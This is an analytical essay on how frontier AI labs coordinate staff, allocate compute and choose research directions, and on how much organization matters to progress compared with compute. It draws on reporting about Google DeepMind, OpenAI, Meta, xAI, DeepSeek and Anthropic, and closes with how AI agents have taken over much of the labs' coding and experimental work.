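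The drawback is that almost nobody has direct contact with another team. A message between engineers on different teams has to go through both leads, which takes three conversations. If an important detail survives each conversation 90 percent of the time, it reaches the other engineer only 73 percent of the time. A lead also has to realize that the detail is worth passing on. An engineer who changes how the code computes a penalty may see no reason to tell the people who set the optimizer, who may have no reason to ask.

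Labs also deliberately restrict what their staff share with each other. In May 2024, Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, managed just over 40 people, according to 80,000 Hours. ZenML's summary describes teams that had since grown to hundreds, with only some people allowed to know about certain "compute multipliers", techniques that get more capability out of the same compute. This secrecy makes leaks less damaging but also makes it harder to notice when two techniques interfere with each other.

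On a small project, a few people can hold much of this knowledge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, credits 17 people by role, and one of them, Takashi Kodama, appears in ten of the eleven categories. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits the same four people with all five training tasks, from building the software to "emergency debugging". *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists 68 people under pre-training data alone. At least four of them also worked on the architecture, and people who work on two teams can spot problems that a chain of team leads would miss. The credits don't show who talked to whom, though.

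### How much of the coordination was discovery?

In the GPT-4.5 conversation, Altman also asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with what OpenAI now knew. Alex Paino, who worked on machine learning, estimated five to ten people. A team of ten has only 45 pairs of people to keep in contact, so if Paino was right, most of the coordination in a large project goes into finding out what to do. The small team would still have to agree on one data mixture and one architecture that suited the chips, but it would already know which choices worked and which warnings it could ignore.

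The estimate is untested, and the "hundreds of people" worked on GPT-4.5, a much larger model, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The small team would also inherit software, data and a working cluster from many other people, so it would benefit from some of the original coordination without having to repeat it.

Any staff would need some coordination because they all work on the same model. Even copies of a single tireless researcher would have to agree on one version of everything that goes into the run, and a restart would interrupt all their work at once. But they would have much less need for shifts, handoff meetings and team leads, which exist mostly because of human limits.

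*No Second Run* offers some evidence of how much work those human limits waste. Its researchers found that the typical waste in a long run was investigating a question that someone had settled weeks earlier. They built a shared record of metrics, code changes and failed fixes, and used AI agents to search it. With its help, they solved five cross-team problems in about a month. They thought such problems could otherwise take months, but they had no comparison project. People also still chose which data problems to pursue first and approved the fixes.

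Discovery is harder to assign to either side. Each frontier run is new, so a lab can't avoid discovery by hiring ten people who already know the answers. Paino's estimate shows how much less work it takes to repeat a run than to do it the first time, but it doesn't separate the experiments that the first attempt needed from the effort of telling hundreds of people the results. AI researchers that could read everything might save most of the communication effort, but they would still have to run the experiments, and some faults appear only after weeks of training at full scale.

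## Who sets the research direction, and how do ideas win support?

Choosing a lab's research direction takes two skills that people often treat as one. The first is judging which ideas are good, usually without knowing whether they will work, and this is what "research taste" refers to. The second is persuading colleagues and leaders to commit staff and chips to those ideas.

A researcher can be good at judging which ideas will work but bad at winning support for them, or the reverse. A quiet researcher may correctly predict that a new training method will scale but never get the chips to prove it, while a colleague with a worse idea gets a whole team with the help of a friend among the research leads. When an idea fails to attract support, outsiders can rarely tell whether the idea was wrong or its author argued for it badly.

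Two reports explain Google's weakness in AI coding differently. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers blamed delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One of them said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, which would make the failure one of judgment. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, two sources told Cai (2026) that coding lacked resources partly because compute was scarce and partly because Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. In that case, some leaders may have judged correctly but failed to persuade the others. Better forecasts would help with bad judgment, but a lab whose leaders can't agree may need someone who can make the final decision.

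### Google gives one person the final say

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced new leadership for Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab and had led it since, gave up day-to-day control to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. He oversees frontier research and the development of Gemini and the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google (2026). Google told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions.

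Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding effort, had already moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions since Google Brain and DeepMind merged, and had frustrated people on both. Google denied that power was shifting to California. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

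The announcement partly formalized a role Kavukcuoglu already held. Five of Cai's sources said he had overseen model development for more than a year. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive post, but one source said he had used his standing to push resources toward particular areas, such as AI that can improve itself without human help.

DeepMind had also been changing how it does science. For years it gave each "grand challenge" its own team. The best-known result is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold2 authors over the previous year. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) lists their new work as Gemini-related projects, enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and drug discovery at a sister company. DeepMind confirmed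 the moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Pushmeet Kohli, a research vice president, said the strategy had "evolved". The Next Web described the new approach as building Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and automate parts of research, instead of assigning a team to each problem.

A spokesperson told Scientific American (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*) that many of these moves had happened more than a year before the August reshuffle, so the reshuffle didn't cause them. The moves also don't prove that Gemini pushed out good science. John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself, found the breakup "not surprising" because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had largely passed that test. Debora Marks, a computational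 biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same.

Most research has no such finish line, so a project's survival can depend on who protects it. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of Gemini's original technical leads, left Google in August to found a startup. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research not directly connected to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to that research. The projects were as good as before, but they had lost the leaders who protected them, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team had lost Sutskever.

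### Working from the bottom up at OpenAI

In July 2025, shortly after leaving OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen published an account of his year there as an engineer who helped launch the coding agent Codex. Soon after joining, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and was told there wasn't one, though OpenAI had one by the time he wrote. The leader of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". A few people would start a project without asking permission, and a team would form around it if it showed promise.

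Managers in this system have to interest people rather than instruct them. In French-Owen's experience, most research happened because someone had got a researcher interested in a particular problem, and a problem that seemed boring or already solved would probably attract nobody. The best research managers connected separate efforts and combined them in a bigger training run. Several teams also built the same tools, and he saw about half a dozen code libraries for jobs such as managing queues.

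Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, picked out French-Owen's description of how small experiments feed into bigger training runs as something outsiders rarely see. Fidji Simo, then one of OpenAI's top executives, described a similar path in *Joining OpenAI at 10*, written for the company's tenth anniversary in December 2025. She wrote that the field's biggest breakthroughs, including the GPT series, had begun as passion projects of one or two researchers. Small groups refined the promising ones, and more people joined later. An executive's anniversary post is bound to flatter the company, but French-Owen gave a similar account after he had left.

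Codex was less purely bottom-up than either description suggests. In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. Small groups then built three or four prototypes before the company decided to push for a launch. It merged two teams, and about 17 people built the product in seven weeks. When they needed experienced ChatGPT engineers, they asked the managers and had two the next day. So OpenAI chose the goal, and the small groups worked out what the product should be. They had little persuading to do, because the company already wanted a coding agent and they had several prototypes to show it. French-Owen doesn't mention any opposition to Codex, so its success is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats ideas its leaders don't want.

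He concluded that the best ideas "do tend to win" at OpenAI. He wrote that many of its leaders had risen through good ideas and execution, despite being poor at presentations and political maneuvering. But he added in a footnote that this might be changing, because OpenAI was hiring more senior leaders from outside.

### Two ideas that left Google

In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor other companies' models could answer. He became convinced that AI needed to get much better at understanding what was happening in images. According to Advisor Perspectives, he discussed this with some colleagues and quickly concluded that he wouldn't get enough compute for it at Google. He left to found Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning.

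Dai gave up on Google without getting a formal refusal, so its leaders may never have considered the idea. His evidence was also limited. The board game proved that there was a problem, but not that Dai had a solution or how much compute one would take.

Ioannis Antonoglou had a stronger position inside Google. He had worked on AlphaGo, the system that beat one of the world's best Go players, and later on Gemini. He thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its broad first training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and in 2024 they left to found Reflection AI, which later trained Beam. Antonoglou said it "wasn't clear" at the time that Google would take this path.

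Antonoglou was right about the direction. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and other labs soon followed. It's harder to say how big a mistake Google made. Antonoglou complained about the amount of compute, and a lab can agree that a method matters but disagree about how much compute to give it this year. Journalists also have more reason to interview people whose rejected ideas later looked good, so readers hear little from researchers who left a lab over an idea that then failed.

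### OpenAI's shift toward ChatGPT

By early 2026, OpenAI's researchers were making similar complaints. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report from February, drew on ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. In December 2025, Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests. Several people said OpenAI often refused compute to researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected. Two months earlier, Simo had used Sora as an example of how OpenAI's products begin in research.

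Three senior people had left over the shift, according to the report. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had suggested that OpenAI was favoring research that promoted the company. The third was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning.

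Tworek wanted to pursue continual learning, in which a model learns from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said that leaders rejected his requests for more staff and compute, which led to a standoff with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model architecture was more promising. Tworek didn't fail for lack of connections, since he had spent seven years at the company, had led one of its most important projects and could argue with the chief scientist directly. Two experts disagreed about an uncertain question, and the one who controlled the compute prevailed. Whether Pachocki was right depends on how well continual learning would have worked with the staff and compute Tworek requested.

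Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the report's description of the company. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects had come from the bottom up. His account doesn't directly contradict the complaints, because research on language models can be long-term and foundational. A lab could spend most of its compute on such work and still refuse nearly everyone who studies something else. A breakdown by topic would be more informative than either side's general description.

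French-Owen's favorable account is also compatible with the criticism. He worked on a coding product built on language models, close to the company's priorities, and he left before the code red. One person familiar with OpenAI's research told the Financial Times that work outside the central teams was becoming "increasingly political", which someone on a central team might not notice.

### The price of evidence

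Small-scale results, working demonstrations and a leader's backing have all helped ideas win support, but they don't help every idea equally. A researcher can first test a change to the training data on two small models, but a new architecture may look worse than the old one until somebody has worked on it for months. If each researcher can use 50 units of compute without special permission, they can properly test a data change that takes 5 units but not an architecture that takes 500. Even fair leaders would then see good evidence mostly for ideas that take little compute to test.

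The employees who received too little compute to validate their research needed results to win the resources that would let them get those results. A leader like Brin can help by sending chips toward an idea before there is evidence for it, but a leader's backing can also keep a bad idea going after there is enough evidence to drop it.

Other researchers choose work that comes with chips, as Dai described at Google. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that some people at leading labs work on language models even though they are more interested in other things. He described compute, promotion and a share in the glory of a big training run as the carrot, and having no chips as the stick, Advisor Perspectives reports. A leader who asks such researchers for new ideas may mistake their answers for agreement among experts.

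### When staff act together

Researchers who can't change a company's course alone sometimes try as a group. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months arguing against the deal internally and tried to enlist Jeff Dean. He resigned in June. According to Nolan, a group of DeepMind staff in London also began campaigning for a union, which Google declined to recognize voluntarily. Google instead offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

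Staff at OpenAI seem to have achieved more. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had also supported a petition known as "pacing the frontier".

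Their bargaining power comes from scarcity. The best-paid researchers have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lab that loses a group of them can't quickly replace what they know. But the employees' account may exaggerate their influence. OpenAI said its policy positions depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing, and Curi's sources said executives had also reacted to safety incidents and a political backlash. The day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi read this as a limit on dissent, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe.

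Nearly all of these campaigns were about contracts, laws and safety, so they are weaker evidence that staff can move compute from one line of research to another. It's easy to sign a letter against a military contract because the signatories all want the same thing, but many of those who signed a letter demanding more compute for continual learning would in effect be agreeing to less for their own work.

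### Does persuasion filter out bad ideas?

Researchers who have to convince skeptical colleagues must run experiments, answer objections and find out whether anyone else believes in the idea enough to work on it. This process often filters out weak proposals. A lab that funded everything would also spread its compute too thinly to do the most important work, a problem that worried Pachocki. According to French-Owen, the process worked well enough at OpenAI that people with poor political skills could still become leaders.

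The opposing argument is that persuasion rewards people for knowing the right leader. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that access to compute at Google DeepMind influences which leaders researchers align themselves with. A former senior OpenAI employee said that anyone outside the main bets felt like "a second-class citizen". Researchers could once also prove an idea's worth by publishing it and convincing scientists elsewhere. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, which leaves the researchers who wrote them more dependent on opinion inside the company.

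Both can be true of the same lab. A hypothetical lab has 100 proposals, 20 of them good, and enough compute for 32. Well-connected people make half of the proposals, and their ideas are no better or worse than everyone else's, so each half contains 10 good ideas and 40 bad ones.

| How the lab chooses | Good ideas funded | Bad ideas funded | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery, on average | 6.4 | 25.6 | 20% |
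| Leaders apply one standard to everyone | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Leaders favor the well connected | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| – proposals from well-connected people | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| – proposals from everyone else | 5 | 2 | 71% |

The biased leaders still filter out bad ideas far better than a lottery would, but their bias makes the lab miss two good ideas out of 16. Because research results are very uneven, one of those two might have been worth more than everything else the lab funded.

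The last two rows suggest a way for a lab to detect the problem. If projects from people without connections succeed much more often once funded, those people probably had to meet a higher standard. The comparison is straightforward here because the two groups' ideas are equally good. In a real lab, people may have connections because their earlier ideas worked, in which case favoring them is partly sensible.

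Labs also rarely learn how their rejected ideas would have turned out. Researchers who leave to pursue those ideas provide some evidence, but it isn't a clean experiment because people also leave for money. DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for cash offers and stock in companies about to go public. Those who leave for their ideas then have to persuade investors instead of the lab. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion for a startup now valued at $5.1 billion. So far, the funding is better evidence of his ability to win support than of whether his idea will work.

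## How much of a lab's progress depends on how it is organized?

Lobbying, poor coordination and badly chosen research directions all slow a lab's progress, but it's hard to say by how much. Researchers' working hours are a misleading measure, and comparisons between labs don't separate the effects of organization from those of talent, data and luck. The evidence still rules out some extreme answers.

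### Why working hours are a poor measure

Suppose a flagship run will use 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. Three research leads spend an hour each choosing between two mixtures of training data. If the run would need 10 percent more training to reach the same quality with the worse mixture, the wrong choice adds 1.44 million chip-hours. An engineer spends 200 hours making a 100-chip experiment run 10 percent faster, which saves 14,400 chip-hours over the same 60 days. In this example, three person-hours of deciding can affect 100 times as much compute as 200 hours of engineering.

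The value of deciding well also depends on how much more often the leads choose correctly than their colleagues would, not only on the amount at stake. If nine in ten competent researchers would have picked the better mixture anyway, replacing the leads with ordinary colleagues would waste 144,000 chip-hours on average. Replacing them would make no difference on average if nobody could have told the mixtures apart in advance.

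Decisions that take little time can also hold up the rest of a project. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report on how labs delegate research to AI agents, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI research can only run as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose that implementing experiments takes 90 percent of a project's time and deciding what to do takes 10 percent. If AI makes implementation ten times faster, the project takes 19 percent as long as before. Deciding is now the slowest stage and accounts for more than half of the remaining time, even though it takes no longer than it used to.

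*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) provides early evidence of how researchers see this question. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, each for an hour. They stressed planning, even though implementing a hypothesis took longer than forming one. One explained that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. Another had spent at least a month implementing different versions of a single technique. More senior participants spent less time on engineering because they had moved toward managing the people who did it.

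Six participants also stressed communication, mostly informal conversations within a project. Only two described organizing chips and training jobs as significant work in its own right, and one of them painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of jobs. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned this work. Only three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, so the interviews probably understate how much of it a frontier lab needs.

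Nobody timed the participants' work, and eight people's impressions can't establish how much planning contributes to a lab's progress. One participant told Owen that the share of working hours AI could take over might greatly overstate or understate AI's effect on research.

### Meta's Llama 4

The best available evidence on how much organization matters comes from labs whose results didn't match their resources. Nobody has run a clean test, which would give two labs the same chips, staff and data but organize them differently.

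Meta is the usual example of a lab that had ample computing power but released disappointing models. In October 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a bigger cluster than any he had seen reported elsewhere. Meta released two of the models in April 2025 to a poor reception. A version tuned for conversation had ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, but the public version ranked far lower. Meta postponed the largest model, Behemoth.

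Zuckerberg responded by reorganizing. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also used enormous pay packages to recruit researchers from rival labs. In August it split the division into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), gave several reasons for Behemoth's problems. Meta had used a way of processing long texts that took less computation but left the model with blind spots. Partway through training, it had changed how the model assigned text to its specialized parts, and it had switched to data from its own web crawler, which it struggled to clean. SemiAnalysis also blamed the organization, saying that no leader decided which of the competing research directions was best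 and that some design choices went into the model without proper tests.

The technical and organizational explanations overlap, because somebody had to approve the untested changes. But it's easy to find bad management in a project that has already failed. OpenAI also launched its GPT-4.5 run with many problems unresolved, and if that model had failed, the same decision would probably look reckless. The loss of talent is another possible explanation. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people credited on the first Llama paper had left Meta.

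We can't separate these explanations by looking at Meta's reorganization either. Zuckerberg evidently thought that chips alone weren't enough, but Meta bought more chips while also changing its leaders, researchers, structure and budget within a few months, so a better model afterward could be due to any of these changes.

### xAI's idle computing power

In 2026 The Information reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but was using only about 11 percent of their theoretical computing power, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. This percentage is called model FLOPs utilization. No lab comes close to 100 percent, and a researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors had trouble exceeding 40 percent.

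At 11 percent utilization, 500,000 chips do as much useful work as 55,000 perfectly used ones. A very efficient lab, at 40 percent, could match that with 137,500 chips, so it would get about 3.6 times as much work from each chip as xAI would.

Some of that loss may be organizational. The Information explained that training tends to come in bursts, with chips less busy while researchers analyze results and decide what to do next. A lab can fill these gaps if it has other experiments ready, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on its Astra model. But utilization also depends on software, networking and the type of work, and a company that buys chips quickly may need time to learn to use them well. xAI had a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends, so an unusual hardware layout is a less likely cause. The memo covered only recent weeks, which may have been worse than usual.

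It also isn't clear how much the inefficiency hurt xAI's models. Musk founded the company only in 2023, and its Grok 4 model led several benchmarks when it came out in July 2025. Musk may have chosen to accept waste in exchange for speed. By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

High utilization doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent utilization when it trained the largest Llama 3 model, so it knew how to keep a large cluster busy. Its difficulties with Llama 4 began with decisions about what to run on the chips, and utilization doesn't measure the quality of those decisions.

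### DeepSeek's small budget

The Chinese lab DeepSeek made substantial progress with much less computing power. In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The whole run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, and engineers never had to roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint. A month later the lab released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivaled OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, more speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵.

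DeepSeek's organization might explain part of this tenfold difference. Liang Wenfeng, its founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the lab didn't usually assign work in advance and that researchers could use its chips without approval. He said multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs, had started as one young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took several months to make it work. OpenAI's staff have described a similar bottom-up approach, so this approach can't by itself explain why DeepSeek needed less compute than OpenAI.

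Copying is a serious rival explanation. OpenAI had announced o1 four months before R1, so DeepSeek knew that reasoning models worked and roughly what they could do. This knowledge helps a lab avoid using compute on approaches that don't work. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, before DeepMind had published the details.

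A lab can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which people in the field loosely call distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train smaller ones. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 percent. The 32-billion-parameter model gained much of R1's ability without anyone repeating the research behind it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of training their models on the answers of its Claude models.

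Luck and selection matter too. Suppose twenty labs with small budgets each have a 5 percent chance of producing a model that astonishes the industry. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent, even if all twenty are equally well organized. Journalists will then ask about the winner's management style and few people will ask about the other labs', so luck can be mistaken for good organization.

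DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered one successful training run and excluded the earlier research and experiments. As Epoch AI points out, AI companies use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so the cost of a run is weak evidence of how efficiently the whole lab did its research.

### The case that compute dominates

Epoch AI asked more generally whether good ideas could make up for having a tenth of the compute. A trick that makes every lab twice as efficient leaves the gap unchanged, so smaller labs need an advantage that larger ones don't share. Smaller labs have some reason to take risks, because a failed experiment costs them less than it would a lab whose runs are many times larger. But larger labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

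Large labs can also copy small ones by reading their papers. Distillation helps small labs more, and according to the analysis it may have narrowed the gap severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The analysis concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, with the caveats that the evidence is limited and a big algorithmic breakthrough could change this.

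Copying also limits how long a well-organized lab can keep its lead. If one lab finds a new training method through better judgment, its rivals may have their own version within months, sooner than they could copy a data center. Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea of reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz (2026, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that he believes compute will ultimately decide the AI race. He heads OpenAI's core infrastructure, so he isn't a neutral judge.

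In September 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create its reasoning models, how much less progress OpenAI would make with 100 times less compute if the smartest people in the world all worked there (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). According to the journalist Xu Chao (许, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*), Brown thought there would clearly be less progress, but not 100 times less.

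This is one person's guess about a situation nobody has observed, and it ranks compute above talent with no estimate of how much more it matters. One simple way to express the difference is to model a lab's rate of progress as *Q* × *C*^α, where *C* is its compute, *Q* is how well its people use that compute, and α is how strongly progress depends on compute. A lab with a tenth of the compute can then keep up only if its *Q* is 10^α times higher.

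| α | Advantage in *Q* needed with 10 times less compute | With 100 times less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times |

If α is 0.5, Brown's answer implies that the world's smartest people would be less than ten times as good as OpenAI's current staff, which few people would dispute. If α is 0.25, it implies that they would be less than about three times as good, which is a stronger claim. Nobody has measured α for a frontier lab. Patel's question was also about talent, which is only part of *Q*, and not about how well people are organized.

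Brown's reason for stressing compute also suggests why direction-setting is important. He argued that AI research, unlike mathematics, has to wait for experiments, many of which must run one after another. Choosing experiments well matters more when a team can run fewer of them. If each experiment takes two weeks, a team can run 26 in a year. A team that wastes half of them learns from 13, while one that wastes a quarter learns from 19 or 20, about 50 percent more with the same chips.

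A lab's compute also depends partly on how it is organized. Labs buy chips with money from investors and customers, who pay partly because of earlier research. A lab that made good decisions in 2022 may have had far more compute in 2026 as a result, and someone comparing labs in 2026 would then attribute its progress to the chips rather than to those decisions.

### Evidence from other organizations

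Research on scientific teams has much larger samples. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It measured whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. A paper has probably replaced its sources if later authors cite it without citing them, and has probably extended them if later authors cite both.

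A paper's disruption score is (*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*), where *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its sources, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only its sources. The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with *i* = 6, *j* = 2 and *k* = 2 scores 0.4.

Papers fell by 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking as teams grew from one member to 50. Single-author papers were about as likely as papers by teams of five to be among the most cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. Differences in topic explained little of the effect of team size, and most of it remained when the researchers compared the same people in smaller and larger teams.

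The finding may not justify breaking up a lab's big projects. Researchers probably choose larger teams for work that is already well defined, so a team's size may result from the kind of project rather than cause its outcome. Citations also can't measure work that labs keep secret, and the number of authors on a paper doesn't show the size of the organization behind it. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had eight authors, but they worked at Google and had its chips. A frontier lab can have small teams that look for new ideas and a very large one that trains the flagship model.

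*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) isolated the effect of management in an experiment on Indian textile plants. A randomly chosen group of plants received free consulting, while the others received only a brief assessment. The consultants introduced practices such as recording quality defects and tracking inventory, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The plants kept largely the same machines and workers, so better organization can increase output by itself. But researchers, unlike the managers of a textile plant, don't always know what they should be making, so a lab can do everything efficiently and still spend a year on the wrong method.

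### What can be claimed

The comparisons are more useful for ranking the causes of a lab's progress than for estimating what percentage of it comes from organization. When one lab has ten times the compute of another, the difference in compute probably matters more than any difference in organization. When their compute differs by only a few times, organization could decide which lab leads, though talent or data could too. Meta's experience with Llama 4 makes it hard to believe that the lab with the largest cluster always leads.

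A reasonable estimate is that a badly organized lab would need between tens of percent and a few times more compute to match a well-organized one. The gap between xAI's utilization and 40 percent is near the top of that range, though some of its causes are unrelated to organization. The textile experiment fits the lower end, if it applies to labs at all. A single bad decision about a flagship run could have a larger effect than either, but such mistakes are infrequent.

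All of these comparisons are between labs that already have people to allocate chips, coordinate teams and choose directions, so they don't measure how much progress a lab would make if nobody did this work. If five labs all get between 80 and 90 percent of their important decisions right, the differences between them will be small, even if a lab that chose at random would achieve almost nothing. Frontier progress could therefore need social and organizational work even if the gap between the best and worst labs is modest.

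Because that gap is modest, AI systems wouldn't need to organize research as well as the best lab does to keep it moving. xAI briefly led several benchmarks, though it later had trouble using its chips. This suggests that a lab with plenty of compute can probably tolerate a good deal of mediocre organization, whether by people or machines.

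## What happened to this work when AI agents took over coding and experiments?

By August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were running for more hours than the people there worked. OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for technical help less often. Anthropic's staff spend more time in meetings and managing agents. Researchers probably also spend more of their time choosing what to do, though the evidence for that is less direct. Nearly all the figures come from the two companies, which sell the agents they are measuring.

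### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI reported in September that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 agent-hours. One researcher can run many agents at once, and those agents can start others. If a researcher gives the same bug to four agents and uses the first good fix, the running time of all four counts, so the ratio can rise without more research getting done.

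Agent use is also very uneven. In August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. AI output grew faster in research than in other departments. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median AI output grew to 56 times its starting level in research, 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department.

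*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's study of its entire workforce. It combines employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interview scorecards with 17 in-depth interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Agents first worked more hours than employees in March 2026. By August the ratio was six to one, counting only interactive agents, which employees direct themselves. In the research organization it was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

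OpenAI's ratio that month was 3.1, about a sixth of Anthropic's. The companies may count hours differently, and neither ratio measures what the agents achieved, so Anthropic's researchers had not necessarily handed over six times as much of their work.

Wilmers and colleagues also tried to measure how agents affected engineers' output. Engineers at Anthropic were making about five times as many commits (sets of changes to the shared code) as they had in late 2025. To separate the effect of agents from other changes, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet done so. They compared each engineer's output with their own output in other months, after removing changes that affected everyone. Output rose sharply after adoption, but the researchers acknowledge that engineers chose when to adopt. An engineer might have started using agents at the beginning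 of a project with a lot of routine code, and would have written more code that month anyway.

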